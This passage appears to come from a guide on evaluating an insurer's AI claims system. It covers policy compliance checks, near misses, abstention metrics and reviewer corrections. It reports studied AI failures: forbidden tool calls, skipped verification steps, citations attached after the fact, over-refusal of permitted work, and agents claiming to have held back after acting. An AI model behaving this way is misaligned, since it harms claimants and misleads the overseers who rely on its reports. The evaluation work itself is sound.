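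People affected by a consequential decision must be able to check it. A householder can look up a clause or dispute a plumber's report, but can't inspect what a model learned in training. Van Dort and Heuss give the example of a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from training and attaches a document that happens to agree. The answer may be right, but the citation gives a false impression of where it came from. Patients without medical training are the least able to notice when such a system is wrong.

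The objection is strongest for general knowledge. A letter doesn't need a source for the statement that water damages wooden floors. But training data can't show what happened in a particular kitchen last week, and what a model learned about insurance policies in general may not match the policy this householder bought. The insurer can therefore require evidence for the facts of the case and the terms of the policy, and exempt common knowledge that no reasonable claimant would dispute.

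Keeping the scores separate also answers part of the objection, because the 34 correct decisions that fail the grounding test still count toward state accuracy. The insurer learns from the failures that those letters need better evidence before anyone sends them.

To check a decision, a householder mainly needs correct citations. If the cited clause excludes gradual leaks, the householder can verify the denial even if the system added the clause after deciding. Faithfulness matters more to the insurer, which has to predict how the system will handle new claims. A system that guesses "burst hose" and then finds a report that agrees will do well until it receives a report that contradicts its guess.

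## Policy compliance: was the action permitted?

A system can put a claim in the right state and still take a forbidden action. For example, it may not pay the $6,400 washing-machine claim without a manager's approval, even though the claim is covered. Of the insurer's 340 decisions, 14 (4.1%) led to a forbidden action. Eight of those were otherwise correct and grounded, so the two previous measures could not have revealed them. Excluding these eight leaves 232 decisions that pass on state, evidence and policy.

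The insurer counts only violations of rules about authority and procedure here. Paying an uncovered claim also breaks the terms of the insurance, but the insurer already counts that error under state accuracy.

A system can violate policy with a tool it is permitted to use, for example by using a payment tool to transfer more than a limit allows. Removing the tool isn't an option, because the system needs it for its ordinary work. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests only violations of this kind. Claude Sonnet 5 had the policy in its instructions and still made forbidden tool calls in 13% to 15% of the episodes designed to provoke one. It also refused about 9% of legitimate requests.

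### From a policy to a set of checks

A tester can turn a written policy into checks in four steps:

1. Split the policy into clauses that the system can obey or break separately.
2. Mark each clause as a permission, a prohibition, a duty or a precondition.
3. Write a test for each clause that uses only events in the log.
4. Set aside the clauses that need judgment and give them to a person.

Five clauses from the insurer's rules might look like this:

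| Clause | Type | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The system may send provisional decisions by letter. | Permission | Sending such a letter never counts as a violation in itself. |
| The system must not change a claimant's bank details. | Prohibition | The log contains no such change by the system. |
| Every denial must include an appeal form. | Duty | Each denial letter has the form attached. |
| A manager must approve any payment that takes the total on a claim above $5,000. | Precondition | A sufficient approval comes before the payment. |
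| The system must refer suspicious claims to an investigator. | Needs judgment | A person reads the file. |

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) expresses such tests as logical formulas. One formula requires that before the system cancels a flight reservation, it has checked that reservation and found that the passenger hasn't flown yet. Another requires refund amounts to come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, which catches invented amounts. A language model drafts the formulas. People validate them and go through the policy clause by clause to confirm that every rule about changing data has a formula if compliance with the rule can be checked from the log.

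Drafts need this review. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn the policies of τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service test, into rules that block tool calls. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules for structural faults. One draft of "authenticate the user before any action" blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate the user. Yu and colleagues also replayed recorded runs and found a rule in another domain that had no structural fault but refused 95.9% of the calls it covered in runs that had completed their tasks. The insurer can likewise run each new check on logs of claims it knows staff handled correctly.

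Applying a fixed rule to a clause that needs judgment can make decisions worse. When Mohsenzadegan and colleagues added fixed rules to one of their methods, its accuracy at detecting conflicts between policies rose by 59 percentage points, but its accuracy at classifying risk fell by 23 points. The gain is less impressive than it looks because the reference answer to every conflict task was "needs review". A clause can also seem simpler than it is. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a checker that rejected a customer's "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" because it wasn't the single word "yes".

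If a clause was never checked, the test hasn't shown that the system complies with it. In a conversation from *PROBE* (2026), a simulated customer repeatedly asked to book for eight passengers, but the agent never attempted a booking, so the check on passenger numbers couldn't run. The insurer should report how many cases gave the system an opportunity to break each clause. If all 14 forbidden actions were payments above the limit, and only 70 of the 340 decisions involved amounts above it, the system broke the rule in 20% of the cases where it could have.

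Some violations depend on facts that the system never saw. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies actions that look normal but break a policy because of a fact such as who receives a document. If the log also lacks that fact, a tester who checks only the log will pass the action. The tester has to add the fact from another record, and the remedy is to give the system access to that fact.

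### The payment limit in pseudocode

Suppose the insurer has decided that the limit applies to the total on a claim. The check is then:

```
allowed = 5000
paid = 0
for each event on this claim, in order of time:
    if event is a manager's approval:
        allowed = max(allowed, event.approved_total)
    if event is a completed payment:
        paid = paid + event.amount
        if event.actor is the system and paid > allowed:
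            report a violation
```

If the system pays $6,400 without approval, `paid` exceeds `allowed` and the check reports a violation. It still reports a violation if the system splits the money into $4,000 and $2,400, because the second payment brings the total to $6,400. An approval that arrives after the payment doesn't change the result. If the log of approvals may be incomplete, the check should return "undecidable" instead of a violation.

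The running total matters because each step can follow its own rule while the process as a whole breaks the policy. *Compositional Policy Violations* gives a constructed example from commercial insurance, in which a manager must review any application with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years. The first document shows $210,000, so the application correctly passes the check. A second document adds $75,000, but the system doesn't repeat the check, and the insurer issues an automatic quote despite total losses of $285,000.

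Earlier steps can also change the number that a check uses. In another of the paper's examples, a person must review any application with at least three irregularities. An application starts with four. One step corrects an address, the next removes a duplicate loss and a third dismisses a difference in floor area as minor. The final check then counts one irregularity and lets the application through without review. To detect this, the tester has to recount the irregularities from the original documents.

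### Action expected, action taken

A system can avoid every forbidden action by doing nothing. The tester therefore also needs to know when the system should have acted. Im, whose study of airline and shop agents supplied the earlier example of a forbidden cancellation, sorts each case by two facts:

| | The system acted | The system didn't act |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer expects the action | Correct action | Missed action |
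| The reference answer expects no action | Forbidden action | Correct refusal |

Suppose 60 of 100 customers are entitled to a payment and 40 are not. A system that pays nobody has a forbidden-action rate of 0/40 and a missed-action rate of 60/60. Reporting only the first rate would make the system look perfect.

A safeguard that blocks forbidden actions can also make an agent fail at permitted ones. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on τ²-bench's airline tasks with and without a program that blocks tool calls that break the policy. The program raised the success rate from 86.5% to 96.9% on tasks where the agent had to avoid a forbidden change, but lowered it from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks where the agent had to make a permitted one. Overall success fell from 64.0% to 57.5%.

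The table can count a wrong action as correct if "action" means any change to the database. In the washing-machine claim, the reference answer is a payment request that waits for a manager. A system that pays the $6,400 itself also changes the database, so the table would record its action as correct. The insurer should make a separate table for each kind of action, such as releasing a payment or requesting approval.

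In a sample of 120 conversations, two human annotators found 53 in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. Im's table flagged 24 of them, including all 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. Because the table missed the other 29, it works better as a first filter than as a full test of compliance.

### Checking the end state or the steps

The end state and the sequence of steps reveal different faults:

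| What the system did | Comparing end states | Checking the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Paid $6,400 without approval | Fail | Fail |
| Paid $6,400, then obtained approval | May pass | Fail |
| Tried to pay $6,400, was stopped by the software, then asked a manager | Pass | Flags the attempt |
| Paid $3,900 on a claim worth $3,100 | Fail | Pass, unless a clause covers the amount |

The attempt in the third row can reveal a serious weakness. In a test reported in *PolicyGuard*, a second model had to approve each change that an airline agent proposed. The second model accepted the agent's statement that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 fare difference. The database rejected the payment because the balance was too low. Nothing changed, and the task got full marks in all four runs. If the database had not checked the balance, the approval would have let the payment through.

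Step-by-step checks can also be too strict. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) describes an agent that is allowed only to look up a product directly in a catalog but searches the catalog first. The customer gets the correct description, but the agent has broken the rule. The process owner should decide whether the extra search matters, and the test case should record that decision.

The value of checking steps depends on the policy. Kang and colleagues found that fixed-order procedures are common in τ²-bench's phone-company policy and rare in its airline and shop policies. The phone company's agent can help a customer repair a connection without changing the database itself, so a check that runs only on database changes could miss a skipped diagnosis. Sharma, Barke and Zorn, in *Willful Disobedience*, address such failures with a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the whole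 log against them.

### The near-miss study

An agent can skip a required check and still reach the correct end state. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, measured how often this happens. In their main example, an airline customer asks to cancel a reservation and says that it was made that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. There are three possible outcomes:

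- The agent looks up the booking time and acts on it.
- The agent doesn't look, and the cancellation breaks the policy.
- The agent doesn't look, but the customer was telling the truth. This is a near miss.

The researchers used an existing tool to turn the airline's policy into guard code that checks whether a change is allowed. For every change an agent made, they ran the relevant guard code on the log. Whenever the code needed a fact, such as the booking time, a search program looked for an earlier tool call that supplied it. The program accepted any call that returned the fact, but not the customer's own statement. If it found no such call and the end state was correct, the researchers counted the case as a near miss.

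Six models, all since replaced by newer ones, were each given a corrected version of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks. Each model attempted every task four times, for a total of 200 conversations per model.

| Model | Conversations with a change to the data | Near misses as a share of these |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 98 | 17.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1% |
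| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 144 | 8.4% |

Im describes the 8% to 17% as a share of conversations that contain at least one change, not of individual calls. Near misses made up 4% to 8.5% of all conversations. For GPT-5-chat, the guard code found explicit policy violations in 24 of the 200 conversations. Another 17 were near misses, all of which would have passed a test of the end state alone.

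Agents most often skipped checking whether a new flight had the status "available". The benchmark originally had no tool for looking up a flight's status, so Rabinovich and colleagues added one. Agents could also get the status from a flight search, but the result may depend partly on how agents handled the added tool.

The program that detects near misses also needs testing. One of the researchers labeled about 400 conversations by hand and found near misses in 7%. The search program written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels exactly, and the researchers used it for the main results. A version written by GPT-5.1-Codex found every near miss, but most of its alarms were false, so it gave rates of 17% and 20% for the two agents in this check. An insurer that generated such a program and didn't check it could report more than twice its true near-miss rate.

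### Is lucky compliance a violation?

The cancellation can be counted as a violation because the agent had no good reason to believe it was allowed. If the agent behaves the same way with a customer who lies, it will break the policy. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a clinic's booking assistant that gives discounts to members. When a patient claimed to be a Gold member, nearly all the agents applied the discount without looking up the membership. Anyone could exploit this, though the test doesn't show the harm because its patients are honest. Kang and colleagues add that a later check can't undo a procedural violation.

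The other answer is no, because the customer was entitled to cancel and nobody was harmed. Im's two annotators initially agreed on policy compliance in only 65% of conversations. They then adopted a similar rule, counting a conversation as compliant if its end state was, even if the agent had corrected missteps along the way. Agreement rose to 74%, but Cohen's kappa was still only 0.31, so compliance remained hard to assess.

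The wording of the clause can settle many of these cases. "The agent must verify the booking time" imposes a duty, and an agent that doesn't verify the time has broken the clause even if the customer is honest. "Customers may cancel within 24 hours" only sets a condition, and the condition was met. A manager's approval doesn't exist until the manager gives it, so paying the $6,400 without approval is a violation even if the manager would certainly have agreed.

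The insurer can count skipped duties as violations and report the remaining near misses separately. It can also test how much the system relied on luck by changing the relevant fact and rerunning the case. In the airline example, the customer would still claim to have booked that morning, but the database would show a booking from three days earlier. If the agent still cancels, the cancellation is an ordinary violation.

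### Allow, verify or refuse

A system about to act can proceed, check something first or refuse. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein trained small language models to make this choice at one point in an airline conversation (*When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*, June 2026). They varied only the input. One version was the full transcript, about 2,100 tokens. Another was a structured summary of about 185 tokens, which listed the customer's request, the evidence so far, the rule that applied and the type of action the agent was about to take.

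They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three answers:

| Input | Model with 3 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Full transcript plus the rule | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Structured summary, including the rule | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Supplying the rule helped both models. The summary helped the smaller model further, but the larger one did best with the full transcript and the rule. A structured summary is therefore not always the best input.

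The smaller model was weakest at recognizing cases that required another check, the step that agents skip in a near miss. It recognized 2% of these cases with the transcript alone and 40% with the summary. With the summary, it also recognized every case that called for a refusal, but fewer than half of its refusals were correct.

The researchers gave the models the correct rule, which a system in use would have to find for itself. The smaller model's score fell from 0.60 to 0.32 when a random rule replaced the correct one, and to 0.21 when no rule was given. When a search program chose the rule, the score was 0.58, even though the program's first choice was the exact rule in only 7% of cases. But the test had just 85 cases from 15 tasks, too few to rule out a substantial loss from relying on the search program.

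The insurer can use the same idea to diagnose its 14 forbidden actions by running those claims again with the relevant clause included in the input. If the system now asks a manager for approval, it probably had trouble finding the clause before. If it still pays, it failed to apply a rule it had been given.

### What formal verification adds and loses

People who write compliance checks by hand can forget a step or forbid a legitimate route. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, look for such mistakes with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The method works as follows:

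1. A language model reads part of a procedural manual and writes a task with a set of checks. For example, an agent must look at the inventory before sending a worker to fetch a monitor.
2. The language model separately writes a formal description of the procedure.
3. The solver searches for a sequence of tool calls that passes the checks but breaks the described procedure. It also searches for sequences that follow the procedure but fail a single check.
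4. Each conflict points to a possible mistake in the checks or the description. The language model proposes a repair, and the solver searches again.

The finished checks produce the same result every time they run on the same log and, unlike a single pass-or-fail score, show which step failed. When Anand and colleagues tested six models, 76% of the 10,895 failed checks involved a missing call, either one the agent had to make or one that had to come before or after another step.

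This precision limits what the test covers. Only 285 of the 703 generated cases made it into the final test, and if complicated cases were more likely to drop out, the remaining ones may be too easy. The solver examined sequences of at most 16 calls, so it could miss a conflict that appears only in a longer one. The checks also cover only tool calls, not what the agent tells a customer.

The method also doesn't prove that the checks match the manual. The same language model wrote both the checks and the description, so the solver can't detect a misreading that appears in both. Anand and colleagues found no such case when they reviewed the validated tests, but they don't claim full certification.

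A mathematical proof also can't show that the rule was specified correctly. *interwhen* (2026) turns a shop's rule on refunds for canceled orders into a small program that runs before each cancellation. A language model writes a formal specification of the rule, then the program and a proof that the program matches the specification. If a specification gave the insurer's limit as $50,000 instead of $5,000, the proof would still be valid.

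He and colleagues report that agents using their system committed no violations on 207 tasks, while the alternatives reached at most 93% compliance. But the system blocks any call that would break one of its formulas, and the researchers measure compliance with those same formulas, so the design should produce a perfect score. The score doesn't measure compliance with clauses that have no formula.

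## Abstention: did the system hold back when the file was insufficient?

State accuracy and grounding covered only claims with enough evidence on file. The abstention measures use all 400 claims, including the 80 that nobody could properly decide from the file:

| | System abstained | System decided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient file | 44 | 36 (premature decisions) | 80 |
| Sufficient file | 16 (needless abstentions) | 304 | 320 |
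| Total | 60 | 340 | 400 |

The table gives three rates:

Abstention recall = abstentions on insufficient files / all insufficient files = 44/80 = 55%

Abstention precision = abstentions on insufficient files / all abstentions = 44/60 = 73%

Over-abstention rate = abstentions on sufficient files / all sufficient files = 16/320 = 5%

Recall is informative only alongside the over-abstention rate, because a system that abstained on every claim would have a recall of 100%. A system that abstained on a random 15% of claims would score about 15% on both measures. The insurer's system had a recall of 55% and an over-abstention rate of 5%, which shows that it does respond to missing information, though it failed to abstain on almost half of the claims with insufficient files.

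Precision depends on the mix of claims. If only 5% of claims arriving after release had insufficient files, and the other two rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 73% to 37%.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines recall differently, adding wrong answers to answerable questions to the denominator. Under that definition, the insurer's 30 wrong decisions on sufficient files would lower its recall to 44/(44 + 36 + 30) = 40%. That figure combines failures to abstain on insufficient files with wrong decisions on sufficient ones, and the two faults have different remedies.

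### An insufficient file and an uncertain model

A file is insufficient if no competent handler could decide the claim from it, for example because the plumber's report is missing. A model is uncertain if it often gets a case wrong even though the file contains everything needed to decide it. A badly worded exclusion, for instance, might lead the model to get a claim wrong that a handler could decide immediately.

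A system can also be reliably right when the file is insufficient. Suppose nine in ten washing-machine floods come from burst hoses, and only those are covered. A system that answers "covered" without a plumber's report will be right 90% of the time, and a reported confidence of 90% may be justified. But if the insurer requires evidence of the cause, every such decision is premature.

| | The model is usually right | The model is often wrong |
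|---|---|---|
| Sufficient file | Decide | Pass the case to a person |
| Insufficient file | Ask for the missing evidence | Ask for the missing evidence |

Each property needs its own label. *SAFE-MR* (2026), a study of rumor detection, records whether a post is false and, separately, whether the supplied evidence is sufficient to justify a decision. Annotators judge sufficiency from that evidence alone, without searching the web or relying on memory. The insurer's experts can label its files the same way. The tester can find out where the model is uncertain by running it several times on each sufficient file and counting how often it is right.

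Many of a system's correct answers can be premature. *EviDial* (2026) examined 42 judgments about depression that the tested models jointly got right. Only 8 had sufficient evidence for the answer. The evidence was partial or absent in 28, and in the other 6 it pointed to the opposite answer.

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) defines sufficiency by how often a particular model answers correctly from the evidence, so the same file can be sufficient for one model and insufficient for another. This definition is useful for predicting whether more evidence would improve an answer, but it would count the 90% guess about the hose as well supported. An insurer that owes each householder a decision based on that householder's own evidence should keep the two labels separate. *CHASE* (2026) points out that a single confidence score doesn't show whether the doubt comes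 from ordinary prediction error or from insufficient evidence.

### Coverage, risk and the cost threshold

Coverage is the share of cases on which the system decides, here 340/400 = 85%. Selective risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong. If premature decisions count as wrong, selective risk is (30 + 36)/340 = 19.4%. Excluding them would give 30/304 = 9.9%.

Suppose the system reports its confidence in each decision, and the insurer lets it decide only above a cutoff. Raising the cutoff lowers coverage, and if the confidence is informative, it lowers the risk too. Plotting the risk at every level of coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. Four points on the insurer's curve might be:

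| Coverage | Decisions | Wrong or premature | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 260 |
| 70% | 280 | 26 | 9.3% | 250 |
| 85% (as tested) | 340 | 66 | 19.4% | 390 |
| 100% | 400 | 116 | 29.0% | 580 |

The curve makes comparisons between systems fairer. A rival system that decides only 70% of claims, with a selective risk of 10%, is about equal to the insurer's system, although the 10% alone may make it look much better.

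The last column assumes a penalty of 5 for a wrong or premature decision and 1 for an abstention. If *p* is the chance that a decision is right, the average penalty for deciding is 5(1 − *p*). This is less than 1 when *p* is above 0.8, so the system should decide only then. In general, if the penalty is *w* for a wrong decision and *a* for an abstention, the threshold is 1 − *a*/*w*.

The table fits this rule. Raising coverage from 50% to 70% adds 80 decisions, of which 66 (82.5%) are right, so the total cost falls. Raising it further to 85% adds 60 decisions, of which only 20 are right, and the total cost rises steeply.

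As tested, the system costs 390 units, slightly less than the 400 it would cost to pass every claim to a person, because 274 of its 340 decisions (80.6%) are right, just above the threshold. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) states that, in general, a system beats abstaining on everything exactly when its accuracy on the cases it attempts exceeds the threshold. It recommends reporting results across the whole range of thresholds so that readers can apply their own costs. If a wrong decision cost 10 units, the threshold would be 90%, and the insurer would do better to pass every claim to a person than to use the system as tested.

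The costs also vary from claim to claim. When a flooded house needs drying equipment today, waiting might cost 3 units instead of 1, which lowers the threshold to 40%. A wrong denial may cost more than a wrong payment, so denials would need a higher threshold. But a confidence cutoff can't replace the check for sufficient evidence, because the 90% guess about the hose would pass the cutoff.

### Can the confidence be trusted?

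The threshold rule relies on the system's own estimate of the chance that a decision is right. It works only if those estimates are calibrated, meaning that decisions rated 80% likely to be right are right about 80% of the time.

The insurer can group its decisions by reported confidence and compare the confidence in each group with the share of decisions that were right. If decisions reported at 85% confidence are right only 65% of the time, and a wrong decision carries a loss of 5 units, the average loss from deciding is 5 × 0.35 = 1.75 units per claim, compared with 1 unit for abstaining.

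A system can pass a calibration check and still be useless for deciding when to abstain. Suppose it is right on 90% of claims with a plumber's report and 30% of claims without one, and the two groups are the same size. If it reports 60% confidence on every claim, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify the files that lack the report.

Li and colleagues therefore also require a model's confidence to rise and fall with the evidence by as much as its success rate does. They trained four models on medical and general questions, showing each question with different pieces of evidence. The models' Brier score, the squared error of their confidence, fell by up to 60%. The insurer can test for this by running some claims with and without the decisive document and comparing the change in confidence with the change in accuracy.

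### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than an abstention and sometimes scores better. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this kind of scoring encourages language models to state falsehoods confidently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of their argument, found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

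They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* is above *t*. For a threshold of 80%, the deduction is 4 points. This matches the insurer's costs because, compared with abstaining, a right decision saves 1 unit and a wrong one costs 4.

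A model may not follow the threshold it is given. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested small and medium-sized open models on short factual questions. An added instruction made the models abstain more, but their abstention rate didn't track the stated threshold. The tester should therefore run the same cases at several thresholds and check that the system abstains more often as the threshold rises.

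In that study, the abstention rate also depended heavily on what counted as an abstention. For one model, it was 20% of replies under one rule and 1% under another that required an explicit declaration. The insurer can avoid this ambiguity by requiring the system to record "decide", "ask" or "pass to a person" for every claim.

### Decide, ask or defer

If a plumber's report is missing, the system should ask the householder for it. It should pass a case that turns on a badly worded exclusion to a person, because more documents from the householder won't help.

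In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (October 2026), Yang and Wu tested whether models distinguish the two. They used 50 synthetic patient cases covering 49 conditions and showed each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its evidence, which gave 200 evidence states. Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra each had to choose whether to diagnose, ask for one more piece of information or defer to a clinician.

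The researchers hid anything that could reveal how complete the record was:

1. The model saw the patient's known details and a list of possible conditions. It didn't see the percentage of evidence revealed or whether any remained.
2. It chose to decide, ask or defer.
3. Only if it chose to ask did it see the remaining questions, without their answers, and pick one.
4. The researchers took the answer from the patient's record, and the model then had to decide or defer.

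If the model had seen the list of remaining questions at the start, it could have chosen "ask" whenever the list wasn't empty, without judging the medical evidence.

The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 states, including 37 of the 50 with full evidence. Qwen asked for more evidence in 80% of the cases with a quarter of the evidence, and in 50% of the cases with all of it, although there was none left to request. Gemini did so in 6% of the full-evidence cases and GPT in 2%.

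Letting Qwen choose its own question may have led it to make a diagnosis more often, but there was no sign that its diagnoses were more accurate. It made a diagnosis in 68% of cases after getting the answer to its own question, compared with 57% after the answer to a randomly chosen one, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. About 65% of its diagnoses were correct after its own questions and 67% after random ones.

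Yang and Wu also ran Qwen on the same states with only two options, to decide or abstain:

| | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

The third option avoided 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses and turned 15 of the 63 abstentions into correct ones, but it lost 43 of the 105 correct diagnoses. Of the 30 diagnoses that were wrong in the end, at least 12 must have been new errors. With full evidence, the share of wrong diagnoses fell by 14 percentage points, but this is less impressive because half of those cases ended with a request that nobody could fulfill.

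The study can't show which model chose best. Each case is labeled with a correct diagnosis but not a correct action, and a quarter of the evidence may be enough for one condition while all of it is too little for another. Yang and Wu count a decision on incomplete evidence as unsafe only if the diagnosis is wrong, so lucky guesses aren't counted. The models also ran with different provider settings, and GPT had its reasoning turned off. The insurer can get a clearer result by having experts label each insufficient file with the right kind of abstention before the run.

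### Do more capable models abstain better?

In June 2025, the evidence suggested that AI models did not hold back when they lacked the information to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions left out a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it. Others had a false premise or no known answer. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to how often they abstained correctly.

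Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the versions without that training. Their reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but they still gave a definite answer.

The earlier finding rests on only two models, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six pairs of models and also found that reasoning training widened the gap between answering and abstaining. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) give the example of a question about a 36-minute payphone call. The question states that the price drops after the sixteenth minute but omits the initial price. Models detect the omission but still make up a price and calculate an exact total.

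Much of this problem is easy to fix, at least in small models. Telling Qwen3-4B to abstain from questions it couldn't answer from the given information raised its success on unanswerable questions from 47% to 75%, while needless abstentions stayed below 1%. Training it on the payphone question alone raised success to 86%, but needless abstentions rose to 3%.

Giving a system access to documents can make it worse at abstaining. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool. Searching raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. An insurer that adds document search to its system should therefore repeat the abstention test.

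Agents show a similar gap. *AgentAbstain* tests them on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one version and refuse the other, which contains a single change that makes acting wrong. A system passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Across 17 models, all since replaced by newer ones, agents passed an average of 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those they should refuse. The best model passed 59.5% of the pairs. When the warning sign appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it.

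Some newer models do much better. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) tested twelve models on questions about changes in satellite images. Twelve questions covered periods with too few clear images to support any conclusion, and each model attempted them three times. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol each abstained in 35 or 36 of the 36 runs. Gemini 3 Flash abstained in 5, although it answered most of the other questions correctly.

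This test of abstention is small, and it is fairly easy because the models could count the clear images. Counting would not be enough for a claim file, which can contain ten documents and still lack the one that matters. The result shows that high recall is possible, but that recall varies too much between models for the insurer to assume it will be high.

### The cost of abstaining too often

In the same satellite study, three of the GPT models had the opposite fault of abstaining too often. On 41 questions that required mapping changes from images, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra declined to answer in 46% to 67% of runs, usually after two or three tool calls and without viewing an image. When they answered, they were right 85% to 98% of the time. These abstentions can't all have been justified, since Opus 5.5 consistently answered nearly half of the questions that GPT-6 Astra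 always declined.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol abstained in fewer than 5% of runs on the wider set of image questions while identifying nearly every insufficient case. A system can therefore achieve high recall without frequent needless abstention.

A system can also abstain often without being good at judging when it should. Wilcox and colleagues gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. They then replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, so that abstaining was the only right choice. ChatGPT Astra abstained in 74% of these cases, but it had abstained in 63% when the correct answer was available. About 54% of its abstentions were appropriate, compared with 50% for random abstention. On average, removing the correct answer raised the eight models' abstention rates by only five percentage points.

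Astra may have lacked the information to answer the questions on which it needlessly abstained, because the models had to work without the research papers. It had the best overall score of the eight models. This explanation is weaker for an insurer's system, which is given the file.

Training a model to abstain can make it too cautious. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models that other researchers had trained this way. One model's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%, mostly because it attempted fewer of them. It was about as accurate as before on the questions it attempted. The insurer should therefore set a limit on over-abstention as well as a minimum for recall. At the current over-abstention rate of 5%, a year with 8,000 sufficient files would produce 400 needless referrals.

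### Does the reason name what is missing?

A correct abstention may still be unhelpful if the system asks for the wrong thing. If the plumber's report is missing and the system asks for more photographs, the householder will send them and wait, and the claim will still be undecidable. When the tester has made a file insufficient by removing a document, the grader can compare the system's request with what was removed. When a file is naturally incomplete, an expert has to write down the missing fact in advance.

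In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the components of a shopping platform's business assistant to give one of four reasons for abstaining: an ambiguous request, missing information, a function the component lacks, or a request meant for another component. Human annotators chose the category and wrote down what was missing or unclear. Model judges identified the right label in 88% to 90% of 1,202 examples. The researchers had refined the judges' instructions on these examples, so accuracy on new ones may be lower. Checking the category is also only a partial test, because "missing information" would be correct even for the useless request for photographs.

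A stronger test is to supply what the system asked for and run the claim again. With the plumber's report added, the system should decide correctly. The tester also needs a control run with an irrelevant document, since Qwen often went on to diagnose after receiving a random piece of information. If the system decides after either document, its request is weak evidence of what it needed.

The stated reasons can also help explain the 16 needless abstentions. If the reason given is that the plumber's report is missing when it is in the file, the problem is in finding or reading documents. If the reason is an unclear exclusion, the model may be uncertain or the policy may need rewriting.

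Finally, the grader should confirm that the system held back. In 17.8% of the *AgentAbstain* runs that called for abstention, the agent didn't take the harmful action, but it also didn't refuse or ask a question, so the user wouldn't know anything was wrong. In another 2.6%, the agent claimed to have held back after it had already acted or given the answer it should have withheld. A grader that reads only the final message would count these claims as correct abstentions.

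## Human correction: what reviewers change, and whether they are right

The fifth measure uses the corrections that the claims handler made when reviewing each output as if it were about to go to the householder. A handler can spot faults that the other four measures miss, such as a letter that nobody outside the company would understand. But handlers also overlook errors and sometimes replace a right decision with a wrong one. The tester therefore has to check the corrections as well as count them.

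### Five kinds of correction

A log that records only "approved" or "edited" treats a fixed typo and a reversed denial alike. The insurer can sort changes into five kinds instead:

| Kind | Example from the washing-machine claim |
|---|---|
| Decision reversed | "Not covered" becomes "covered", or a decision becomes a request for the plumber's report. |
| Reason rewritten | The conclusion stays the same, but the letter now relies on a different clause. |
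| Evidence added | The handler cites the plumber's report for a statement that had no source. |
| Action changed | The handler replaces a direct payment of $6,400 with a request for a manager's approval. |
| Wording only | The handler shortens a sentence without changing what it claims. |

One review can include several kinds of change, and the log should record each one, along with the text before and after and the handler's reason. "Wording only" should apply only when none of the other four kinds does.

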